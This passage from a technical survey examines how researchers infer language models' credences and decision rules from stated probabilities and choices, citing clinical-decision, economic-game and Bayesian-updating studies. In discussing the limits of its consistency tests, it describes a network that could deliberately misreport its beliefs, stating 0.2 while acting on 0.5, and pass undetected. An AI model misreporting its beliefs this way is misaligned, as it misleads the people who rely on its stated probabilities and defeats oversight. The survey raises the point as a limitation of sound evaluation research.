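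Even moderate sharpening distorts iterated learning. If an observer with a flat prior squares its posterior before drawing each estimate of a coin's probability of heads, the estimates become more concentrated near 0 and 1, and their standard deviation settles at 0.33 instead of 0.29. The chain no longer recovers the observer's prior, even though the observer still samples its answers and the starting point has no effect in the long run.

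### Fitting the rule together with the beliefs

Two studies from 2026 estimate the decision rule jointly with other parts of the observer. Both can do this because they fix in advance what the observer believes about its task.

In the four-cue game of *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, the biased cue shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time, and the player names it after 2 to 15 rounds of sampling. The fitted model gives each cue k a probability

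P(k) ∝ ω_k · exp(κ_f · m_k)

where m_k is the evidence for the cue in memory, κ_f is the sharpness of the final choice, and ω_k is a preference for certain answers regardless of the evidence. Another parameter, β, controls how memory weights the rounds. A positive β favours recent evidence and a negative β favours early evidence. Changing the order of the same observations therefore changes the effect of β, while κ_f scales all the evidence equally, and this allows the fit to separate them. The exception is a player who answers almost at random. If memory barely affects the choice, the choice reveals little about memory.

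For GPT-5, κ_f was 0.67 at low reasoning effort and 2.06 at high effort, compared with 1.71 for people. β was close to zero in all three cases, so in the fit, most of GPT-5's improvement comes from a sharper final choice rather than better memory. For gpt-oss-20b, β moved from −2.34 to −0.05 and κ_f from 0.25 to 1.60, although the first β is uncertain because κ_f was so low.

These interpretations assume that every player starts with a prior of 0.25 on each cue and uses the true rates of 90 and 50 per cent. The instructions stated the rates, but they didn't say that each cue was equally likely to be the biased one. Without these assumptions, the temperature trade-off returns. At low effort, GPT-5's fitted final choices are the same as those of a player with κ_f = 1 who believes that the rates are about 86 and 58 per cent, so what looks like a blurred choice could be a belief that the evidence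 is weak. For the player with κ_f = 1, ω is also indistinguishable from a prior in the final choice. The fitted weight of 0.43 on cue A could be a preference for the letter A or a belief before sampling that A has a 43 per cent chance of being the biased cue.

The study tested whether it could recover its parameters from simulated games, but the simulations used the same assumptions, so they couldn't reveal this ambiguity. The choices made during sampling might help resolve it, because the model gives evidence more influence as a game goes on but keeps the bias constant. A prior whose influence grew along with that of the evidence would leave a different pattern. Using this difference would depend on the model having the right schedule for how the evidence's influence grows.

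*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) separates preferences from precision, the inverse of the noise scale T. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played games in which they chose how much to contribute to a public good, how much to contribute to preventing a shared loss, or how much to take from a common resource. The fit estimates the weight each model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It also estimates precision, discounting of later rounds, short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat actions, and random lapses.

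To fix the scale of utility, Abels and colleagues require the sizes of the material, equality and environmental weights to sum to one. This is a convention. The choices can identify the exchange rate between outcomes, such as how many tokens a unit of environmental benefit is worth. Precision also depends on the convention. A model with a material weight of 0.5 and a precision of 40 responds to its own payoffs as sharply as one with a material weight of 1 and a precision of 20, so a higher precision doesn't by itself mean more consistent choices about money.

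A player's beliefs about its partner could also be mistaken for preferences, because it may contribute little if it expects the partner to contribute nothing. Abels and colleagues therefore used scripted partners, told the models the script, and assumed that the models believed it. They varied the stakes over 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helps distinguish a steady preference from random variation.

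The joint model predicted held-out choices better than a model that assumed nearly perfect optimisation, and better than one that kept the preferences in the models' instructions and fitted only the behavioural parameters. The preferences fitted to the games differed from those fitted to 15 separate choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study. The models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in those tasks, but gave it almost no weight in the games. This gap persisted in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning can't fully explain it.

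Better predictions still don't show that the fit has separated preferences from decision errors correctly. Abels and colleagues point out that a low contribution could reflect little concern for others, poor planning or discounting of future benefits, and that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique separation. When they instructed the models to value only the environment, the average fitted environmental weight was 0.98 in the game about preventing a shared loss and 0.42 in the common-resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-resource game, or they may have misjudged how their choices would affect the resource, and the fit may have recorded that error as a weaker preference.

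## Testing a model's stated probabilities against its decisions

Researchers who infer a network's losses from its stated probabilities and its decisions assume that it acts on the probabilities it states. A single case can't test this assumption. If a network gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of disease and then clears the patient, its loss function may penalize false alarms heavily. Over many patients, though, some combinations of stated probabilities and decisions don't fit any loss function.

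In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive two tests from this idea. They apply both tests to the four diagnostic tasks and the models from their work on clinical cost ratios.

### Two tests that need no utility function

For each patient description x, the researcher asks the network for the probability of disease, p, in one conversation and for a decision in another, so that neither answer can influence the other. The researcher also needs the true diagnosis θ, which the network never sees.

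The tests check whether a near-rational agent could believe p and still make these decisions. Such an agent chooses the probability λₐ of each action a so as to maximise

Σₐ λₐ · [Σ_θ p(θ | x) · u(a, θ)] − C(λ)

The inner sum is the expected utility of the action. C is a strictly convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions instead of always taking the best one. One choice of C gives the softmax, and others give agents whose preferences vary randomly between occasions. The class also includes some agents that guard against the worst case. The researcher does not have to know u or C.

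The sufficiency test relies on x entering the formula only through p. Two patients with the same p must have the same chance of being flagged, and any remaining randomness is unrelated to who is ill. So among patients with the same stated probability, the disease should be as common in those flagged as in those cleared.

Suppose a network gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of disease and flags 50 of them. If 20 of the flagged patients and 10 of the cleared ones have the disease, the stated probability is right on average, but the decisions contain information about the diagnosis that the stated probability doesn't. Except by chance, no near-rational agent that believed the probability was 0.3 for every patient would produce this pattern, whatever its utilities.

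The monotonicity test requires the decisions to shift in a consistent direction as p rises. With two actions, this means that the probability of flagging never reverses direction. With three, the share of deferred patients can rise and then fall, so the test uses a weighted sum. Let dₐ = u(a, disease) − u(a, healthy), and let qₐ(p) be the share of patients with stated probability p who receive action a. Then

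Σₐ qₐ(p) · dₐ

must never fall as p rises, and must rise whenever the shares change.

In the earlier screening example, where a missed case costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, rescaling d to run from 0 to 1 gives 0 for clearing, 0.8 for deferring and 1 for flagging. Suppose that at stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the network defers on 20, 70 and 25 per cent of patients and flags 0, 10 and 70 per cent. The average rescaled d is then 0.16, 0.66 and 0.90. It rises with the stated probability, so the network passes the test even though it defers most often at 0.4.

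A researcher who doesn't know d can search for values that fit the choices. Yamin and colleagues sort the patients into five groups by stated probability and find the d that makes the smallest step between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If the smallest step is negative even at that d, no utility function can explain the choices.

### Why the utility must ignore the patient's description

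No network could fail either test if the utility could depend on x as well as on the action and the diagnosis. We could then assign a utility of 1 to whatever the network does for each patient and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour would maximise a utility defined this way, even if the network had no belief about the disease.

Yamin and colleagues therefore exclude such utilities, and accept that this is a choice about how to interpret behaviour. Suppose that the flagged patients in the example are all old and the cleared ones all young. The network's actual belief may be that both groups have a 30 per cent risk, and it may flag the older patients because its utility function penalises a missed case more at their age. If older patients are ill more often, the network fails the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues would count the information in its decisions as part of its belief, because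 no observation can distinguish a preference that correlates with the disease through x from a belief about the disease.

The penalty C can't depend on x either. They note that one form of C describes an agent that balances utility against departures from a default policy, as in many methods for fine-tuning language models. But the default in those methods is an earlier version of the model, whose choices vary with the prompt. A fine-tuned model could therefore fail the sufficiency test because of tendencies it kept from that earlier version, even if it stated the belief that guided the rest of its choice.

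### What passing the tests leaves open

Passing the sufficiency test shows little by itself. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that picks its actions at random and states random probabilities. It passes because its actions carry no information about the diagnosis. A network that stated the exact probability of disease given the description would also pass, even if it chose its actions by the first letter of the patient's name, because nothing else in the description could improve on that probability.

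The monotonicity test would usually detect both agents, since their actions don't follow the stated probabilities. But the test allows any utility function, including one that favours clearing the sickest patients and flagging the healthiest, so a network that did this would pass.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data match some near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities if and only if both conditions hold. (For sufficiency, C need only be convex, not strictly convex.) They say that passing the test is closer to failing to falsify the stated beliefs than to proving them, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

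A network could misreport this way by stating 0.2 when it acts on 0.5, as in the earlier case, and scaling all its other odds by the same factor. Patients with equal credences still get equal stated probabilities, and the groups stay in the same order, so neither test can detect the distortion when there are only two possible states. The same trade-off between beliefs and utilities makes choices alone ambiguous. Passing the tests therefore supports how the stated probabilities group and rank the patients, but doesn't confirm the numbers themselves.

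### Results in four clinical settings

The heart-disease cases came from hospital records that paired electrocardiograms with heart ultrasounds, and the diabetes cases came from a US telephone health survey. A paediatric expert built the probabilistic models behind the fever and infant-crying cases. Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases from each setting and asked the questions about each case five times. They asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if forced, and recorded "defer" when it answered no to the first question.

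They first estimated how much information a model's decision adds about the true diagnosis beyond its stated probability. The 95 per cent interval was entirely above zero for all 16 combinations of model and setting, so every combination failed the sufficiency test. The estimates ranged from 0.02, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, to 0.42, for Llama-4 Scout on infant crying.

To measure the violations in more practical terms, they trained one statistical model to predict the diagnosis from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error on held-out patients.

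| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Infant crying | 6.9 | 6.3 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. Averaged over the settings, it was about 5 to 6 per cent for both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That holds for fever and diabetes, but for heart disease even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out information that would have reduced the prediction error by a tenth.

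The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations passed with a clearly positive margin, and six had margins that could be zero. Only Llama-4 Scout on fever violated the condition, and only slightly. On infant crying, Llama-4 Scout had both the largest monotonicity margin and the largest sufficiency violation. Its decisions there followed its stated probabilities closely but also reflected a lot that those probabilities left out.

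A sufficiency violation could mean that a model's decisions use information missing from its stated probabilities, but random variation in those statements could also produce one. For the 100 patients for whom the network stated 0.3, its credence may have been 0.4 for some and 0.2 for others, with its statements varying randomly around those values. Its decisions would then separate the two groups better than any single statement could, even though no information was withheld. The models' answers to the same probability question varied, with an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging many answers for each patient before running the test would show how much of the violation comes from this variation.

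Yamin and colleagues also checked whether poor calibration could explain the violations. They adjusted the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies of disease and repeated the information estimate, which stayed above zero and usually increased. This check has limited value because a strictly increasing adjustment only relabels the groups of patients, so it can't affect whether the decisions add information. The method they used, isotonic regression, can also merge groups with different stated probabilities, which discards information and might explain some of the increase.

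The stated probability can also depend on how the researcher asks for it. In one prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the models that they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. Llama-4 Scout's answers to this prompt differed from its answers to the standard prompt by 0.22 (root mean square), while repeated answers to the standard prompt varied by only 0.10. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.07 and 0.09, so the new wording made no visible difference.

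### One credence behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability is a noisy measurement, so it makes sense to combine it with other answers. Smolin and Wilder infer a single credence, z, for each case from a network's 16 answers.

Three of the questions ask how probable the event is: one wants a number, one a range, and one a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the fitted rule is

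logit Pr(act) = a + b · logit(z), with b > 0

where logit(z) is the log-odds, log[z/(1 − z)]. Each decision question has its own a and b. The network is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −a/b, so the credence at that point is its decision threshold. A larger b makes the switch sharper. If b is 3 and a is 4.16, the threshold is 0.2, and the network acts in 8 per cent of cases with z = 0.1 and 83 per cent of cases with z = 0.3.

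The numerical answer follows a Beta distribution whose mean is z:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

A larger φ means less scatter around z. The verbal rating and the range use a version of the decision rule with several cut-off points. The model also fits a flexible distribution of z across cases and assumes that the 16 answers to a case are independent once z is fixed.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters for each network and domain on about 64 per cent of the cases, used another 16 per cent to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. The predictions for the strongest networks ranked the answers well and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance.

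Replacing the straight line in the decision rule with a flexible increasing curve made almost no difference, and neither did adding a second hidden number per case. The answers therefore vary mainly along one dimension. That dimension could be a credence, but a network would produce similar data if it added up a patient's risk factors and compared the total with a different cut-off for each question.

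Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format. They lost few cases for most networks, but kept only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and those may not be typical.

For the best networks, the single numerical answer gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance ranking accuracy that the researchers got by inferring z from every answer except the one they were predicting. It did considerably worse for weak networks.

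Smolin and Wilder also ran a form of the sufficiency test, which checks whether decisions add information about the true outcome once z is given. For highly capable networks, the average violation was below 5 per cent of the outcome's base rate. Yamin and colleagues used different measures and different networks. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, which may have made the violation look smaller.

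### Where the numerical scale comes from

The decisions alone can't show that z = 0.2 means a credence of 20 per cent. If we multiply the odds of every z by four, which adds log 4 to logit(z), and subtract b · log 4 from a, every choice probability stays the same. In the numerical example, credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.31, 0.50 and 0.63, a falls from 4.16 to 0, and the threshold moves from 0.2 to 0.5. Multiplying logit(z) by any positive factor and dividing b by the same factor also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the decision rule can be any increasing curve, the choices determine little more than the order of the cases.

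The Beta equation fixes the scale by assuming that each stated number measures z correctly on average. If a network consistently understated its odds, the fitted thresholds would be lower and the fit would predict just as well. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for how the network ranks two patients by their probability of illness than for a specific credence, such as 0.3 for the first patient.

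### Instructed and inferred thresholds

Twelve of the 13 decision questions provide a partial check on the scale, because they tell the network when to act. Smolin and Wilder gave each instruction in three forms that are equivalent for an agent that minimises expected cost or maximises expected points. For kidney disease, with r = 4, the versions were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
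- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to recommend a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

In general, the threshold is τ = 1/(r + 1). The values of r used were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

They then replaced the separate decision rules with one that applies to all 12 questions:

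logit Pr(act) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

The researchers fitted this rule on two of the three forms of instruction and used it to predict answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then held out a form and a domain together. For the most capable networks, the rule still ranked the decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. A network that had learned a separate habit for each type of question would not be expected to generalise this well. For weaker networks, the predictions became much less accurate.

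The shared rule also narrows the ambiguity about scale because, with τ known, stretching logit(z) changes the predictions in a way that a different β can't undo. Adding a constant to logit(z) still leaves the predictions unchanged, since α can offset it. The instructions therefore help determine how far apart the credences are, but their overall level still depends on the stated probabilities.

That level can be compared with the instructions. If the network acts on the same scale as its stated probabilities, its fitted thresholds should equal the instructed ones. Smolin and Wilder compared the two for three networks, without imposing the instructed thresholds on the fits. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. In the weaker networks, the threshold also depended on the form of the instruction, and was often higher for bets. These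 framing effects were largely absent in the strongest network.

Suppose a weak network states a 60 per cent probability that a patient has an illness, but declines a bet on it at 2 to 1, which has a positive expected payoff at any credence above one third. These answers seem contradictory, but the network might accept the same bet for every patient it rates above 70 per cent. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a network still has degrees of belief, in the sense that one ordering of the cases explains its answers, even though it doesn't convert those degrees into numbers consistently. They also note that risk aversion could explain a higher threshold for bets. Another possible explanation is a reluctance to recommend gambling on a patient's illness, which would reflect the network's utilities rather than its credences.

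Agreement with the instructed thresholds is the best evidence here that the networks' stated probabilities mean what they appear to mean. But the prompts asked the networks to reason in writing before answering, so a capable network could write "about 15 per cent", compare that with the 20 per cent in the instruction, and decline to screen. Its statement and its decision would then agree because both depend on a number it wrote in its reasoning. This would show that the network uses such numbers when the prompt gives a threshold, but it might not use them for the remaining decision question, which asks only whether to screen the patient.

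### Asking for the prior, likelihood and posterior separately

The tests so far concern the network's probability after it has read the evidence. To learn how the network reached that probability, a researcher can also ask for its prior and likelihoods and check whether the answers are consistent. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying how sycophancy affects language models' reasoning, asks a model for the probability of an outcome X, of some evidence E, of X given E, of E given X, and of E given not X. It then compares the stated posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives. *BASIL* makes no claim about internal representations and uses "beliefs" to mean the stated estimates.

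If a network's stated probabilities are inconsistent with Bayes' rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Suppose a network states a prior of 0.2 for a disease and says that a test is positive in 80 per cent of sick patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The posterior after a positive result should be 0.50, but the network states 0.67. It might be using a prior of 0.33, or a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

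Asking about a negative result helps distinguish the two explanations, because the higher prior predicts a posterior of 0.11 and the lower false-positive rate predicts 0.05. But a network that calculates the correct posterior and then doubles the odds when reporting it would state 0.67 for a positive result and 0.11 for a negative one, just like the network with the higher prior. Elicitation adds useful measurements, but interpreting each one requires its own assumption about how the network turns a belief into an answer.

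In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) applied this kind of test to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 420 conversations with each model, they described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and asked for the probability that the man is the doctor. They then told the model that the man (or the woman) had recently performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentages of doctors and nurses of that gender perform surgery. In half the conversations, this question came first.

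The median prior that the man was the doctor was about 0.67 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT-4o. In at least 99 per cent of the trials, the models said that no nurses perform surgery. If the man performed the surgery, Bayes' rule gives

P(man is the doctor | surgery) = π·D / [π·D + (1 − π)·N]

where π is the prior, and D and N are the shares of male doctors and male nurses who perform surgery. When N is zero, the posterior is 1 for any prior above zero. The models' stated posteriors were close to this, and Vitali and Banaji conclude that both models perform Bayesian reasoning to a practically meaningful degree. But with N at zero, the test can't show whether a model used its prior. A model that followed the rule "whoever performed surgery is the doctor" would do at least as well.

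When Claude gave its posterior before the percentages, its median answer was 0.95. No prior can explain this if N is zero. With a prior of 0.67, a posterior of 0.95 requires nurses to perform surgery about a ninth as often as doctors. Claude may have allowed for that in its posterior but rounded the percentage to zero, or it may have avoided stating certainty. When the percentages came first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 1. Asking for the percentages first therefore changed the posterior, so the researcher can't treat the answers as independent readings of one fixed set of beliefs. The order also affected GPT-4o and, less strongly, the people in the original experiment.

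Separate conversations avoid this influence, but they also remove any consistency the shared text provides. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that stronger models' stated probabilities are mostly coherent within one dialogue, while probabilities from different conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that they sum to one. Without reasoning, models also failed to update accurately in a game of twenty questions and in an environment where the exact posterior is easy to calculate. The coherence within a dialogue might therefore come from the model adjusting each answer to its earlier ones.

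An agent can act consistently on probabilities that contradict each other. Yamin and colleagues asked their models for a patient's overall risk, for the risk given each value of an unknown attribute such as age, and for the probability of each value. The overall risk has to equal the average of the other risks, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if half of such patients are over 65, with a risk of 0.4, and the rest have a risk of 0.2, the overall risk has to be 0.3. The models' answers typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

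Vitali and Banaji base their charge of hypocrisy on a second experiment, with 840 conversations per model. The models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4o's median ratings for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness were all 2 and Claude's were all 1, while people's median ratings had been 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji argue that the models condemned the kind of judgement they had just made.

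The models' stated likelihoods in the hospital experiment suggest a different reading. If no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it must be doctors, and the person's statement is false. A low accuracy rating is therefore correct given the models' stated numbers. The people in the original study allowed that some nurses perform surgery, so the prior still mattered for them and the contradiction was real. Ratings of fairness and justness depend on values as well as probabilities, so they alone can't show that a model's beliefs are inconsistent.

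## What a known training objective does and does not settle

Researchers have to infer the loss function for most networks, but they know that a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, was trained with cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, a perfectly trained base model reproduces the probabilities of its training text. This is the best argument that a network's outputs reveal its beliefs. It works for beliefs about which token comes next, but inferring beliefs about anything else requires further assumptions.

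### The proof and its conditions

Let p(y | c) be the probability that token y follows context c in the training text, and let q(y | c) be the network's probability. The network's average loss in that context is

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

where the sums run over the tokens y. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which the network can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. Since log x is at most x − 1,

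Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p · (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The divergence is therefore never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token, so the loss has a single minimum, at the true conditional probabilities.

For example, suppose "rain" follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and "snow" follows it otherwise. A network that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.765 nats, so exaggerating its confidence raises the loss by 0.154 nats.

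The argument depends on three conditions. The network needs enough capacity to represent p. Training has to reach the minimum, with enough text for the average loss on the sample to match the average over the source. And the prompt has to resemble the training text, because each context counts towards the loss only in proportion to its frequency. If one context in a billion resembles the researcher's prompt, an error of 1 nat there adds a billionth of a nat to the average loss. If no context does, the loss does not directly constrain the answer.

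*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on real text, on average over prompts. At the optimum, both equal the entropy of the real text, so a gap between them reveals a failure of these conditions. The overconfident weather model has such a gap, with entropy 0.325 and loss 0.765. But a model that gave "rain" and "snow" 0.5 each would be calibrated, since both quantities would be 0.693, so calibration doesn't establish that q equals p.

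### Calibration without a perfect optimum

No real network reaches the exact minimum of its training loss, but a weaker conclusion can still hold. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies calibration, which requires that when a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70 per cent, that answer is right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The paper proves that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if its loss can't be lowered by a simple adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the most probable answer according to the model's confidence in that answer.

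Suppose a model is right on only 60 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent. Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent on those questions would reduce its loss by about 0.023 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. They fully prove only that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They support the rest of the argument with proofs of weaker claims and with experiments.

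In more than 650 evaluations, the researchers gave Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models trivia, factual and mathematical questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. For every question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematical questions, base models became underconfident when they reasoned in writing first. This fits the theory, because the models couldn't predict their answers before working them out.

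This is good evidence that training with cross-entropy produces meaningful probabilities in ordinary question answering. But calibration is weaker than matching p. If the best available prediction is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.5 for the other half, a network that gives 0.7 to all is calibrated but misses the difference between the two halves.

### Why the training loss need not be the network's utility

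During training, an algorithm uses the loss to adjust the network's weights. The network can't compute the loss when it predicts a token, because the loss depends on which token comes next. The network could have learned to predict text well without valuing accurate prediction. An agent that valued something else, and predicted text accurately only as a means to it, would produce the same outputs.

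We know that the training loss was cross-entropy because developers tell us so. We could not identify it from optimal outputs, because the true probabilities also minimise expected squared error and every other strictly proper scoring rule. Perfectly trained networks would therefore give the same answers under all of these losses.

The difference between training loss and utility matters most when a base model appears to make decisions. Suppose the training text contains doctors' notes, and the doctors flagged 60 per cent of patients with a certain set of test results. After a note with those results, an optimal network gives "flag" a probability of 0.6. This is a prediction about doctors, so fitting a softmax to it would not reveal how much the network dislikes missed cases. The probability reflects the doctors' own priors and losses, which cannot be separated because a change in one can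 exactly offset a change in the other. It may not describe any individual doctor's behaviour either, since some doctors may always flag such patients while others never do.

### The probability of words and the probability of truth

A token's probability also differs from the probability that a claim is true, partly because the same claim can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each answer has its own probability. Nakkiran and colleagues group responses that have the same meaning and add up their probabilities.

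*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) examines what else a researcher needs to turn word probabilities into a posterior. In its clinical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent case remains 0.60.

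Dixon's method starts with a "semantic map" that assigns phrases to states, such as "urgent" or "routine". The researcher adds up the phrases' probabilities for each state, sets aside phrases that express no state, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Rescaling can magnify errors. If the errors in grouping and scoring the phrases total 0.03, and the phrases that express a state have a combined probability of at least 0.80, the errors in the state probabilities sum to at most 0.075. If that combined probability could be as low as 0.20, the bound rises to 0.30.

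The result still isn't a posterior, so the researcher next fits a calibration map on cases where the correct posterior is known and applies it to new cases. In the clinical example, this step might change the 0.60 for "urgent" to 0.51.

Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In simulations with known posteriors, he used 240 scenarios to fit each model's calibration map and kept 100 for the final test. The average Jensen–Shannon error, which is zero when two distributions coincide, was 0.039 for one model and 0.037 for the other. Calibration raised the correlation between the entropy of the word probabilities and the entropy of the true posterior from −0.001 to 0.74. In a test on 200 records of financial-market commentary, the states inferred from phrase probabilities matched a manually checked reference in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 81.5 per cent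 for the probabilities that the same model wrote as numbers.

Simple paraphrases changed the estimates by no more than a preset margin in 94 per cent of comparisons for one model and 100 per cent for the other. When the prompt presented the evidence before the definitions of the states, those figures fell to 71 and 81 per cent, although the information was the same. Replacing a piece of evidence with a contradictory one moved the estimates in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time.

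These results show that word probabilities can carry a lot of information about the correct posterior, but not that the network holds that posterior, and Dixon makes no claim about an internal belief. The calibration map can shift and stretch the log-odds, so it would correct a network that understated all its odds by a factor of four. Fitting the map to correct posteriors therefore removes the distortions that would reveal a mistaken prior.

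Grouping words by meaning also can't correct falsehoods in the text. Suppose 80 per cent of the passages that describe Napoleon's height call him short, although he was about average height for his time. An optimal base model gives "short" and its synonyms a total probability of 0.8, averaged over passages by careful historians and careless writers, whether or not it also encodes that the claim is false.

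To turn this probability of 0.8 into a credence that Napoleon was short, the researcher would need a noise model of the text, giving the probability that writers call him short if he was and if he wasn't. If writers would repeat the story equally often in both cases, the 0.8 is not evidence about his height. Asking the model whether the claim is "true" or "false" does not solve the problem, because the optimal probability of "true" is the frequency with which similar texts label such claims true. A model can therefore be well calibrated to what people write but badly calibrated to the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration result avoids this problem because their reference answers were mostly correct.

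### Two priors that make the same predictions

Even if every text is accurate, the optimal probabilities may not identify a prior over the causes behind the text. Suppose the training text consists of short records of coin tosses, each record from a different coin, and that half the coins land heads with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75. This is a two-point prior. An alternative is the Beta(1.5, 1.5) prior, a smooth distribution that allows every probability of heads between 0 and 1 and is highest at 0.5, which the two-point prior rules out.

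If h is a coin's probability of heads, the probability of a particular sequence with k heads and m tails is the average of h^k · (1 − h)^m over the prior. Multiplying this out leaves only averages of powers of h, up to h^(k + m). Two priors that share the averages of h, h² and h³ therefore give the same probability to every sequence of up to three tosses. These two priors do share them:

| Average over the prior | Two-point prior | Beta(1.5, 1.5) prior |
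|---|---|---|
| h (one head) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h² (two heads) | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| h³ (three heads) | 0.21875 | 0.21875 |
| h⁴ (four heads) | 0.1602 | 0.1641 |

If no record in the training text has more than three tosses, a network that follows either prior has the lowest possible loss. Neither more training text nor more capacity would favour one over the other.

Records of four tosses distinguish the two priors, but only slightly. After three heads, the two-point prior gives another head a probability of 0.732, and the Beta prior gives it 0.750. If the two-point prior generated the text, a network that used the Beta prior would have a loss only 0.0024 nats higher per four-toss record. It would take about 2,100 such records to favour the true prior by 150 to 1. A researcher can read the network's probabilities directly, but the gap of 0.018 between the two predictions may be smaller than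 the network's prediction error.

Longer records separate the priors. After ten heads in a row, the two-point prior still gives 0.750 for another head, while the Beta prior gives 0.885. In the limit, the ambiguity disappears. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) sets out the relevant theorem, Bruno de Finetti's result on infinite exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. Every such sequence is a mixture of independent draws, and only one prior over the possible distributions of those draws produces that mixture. The theorem applies to a language model only if the model's own predictions are exchangeable.

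The prior can also be unique only as a distribution over the coin's bias. If two workshops both make coins with a bias of 0.25, no record of tosses can show how much of the prior probability of that bias belongs to each workshop. As in the blurred-line task, a simple formula could also give all the Beta prior's predictions without using a prior. Here the formula is (heads + 1.5)/(tosses + 3).

### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian inference

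Language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first to interpret it as Bayesian inference were Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how its text unfolds. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out the concept from the text so far. If the model fits the training distribution exactly, its predictions satisfy

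p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This follows from the laws of probability and the assumed structure of the documents, whether or not the network contains a variable for the concept.

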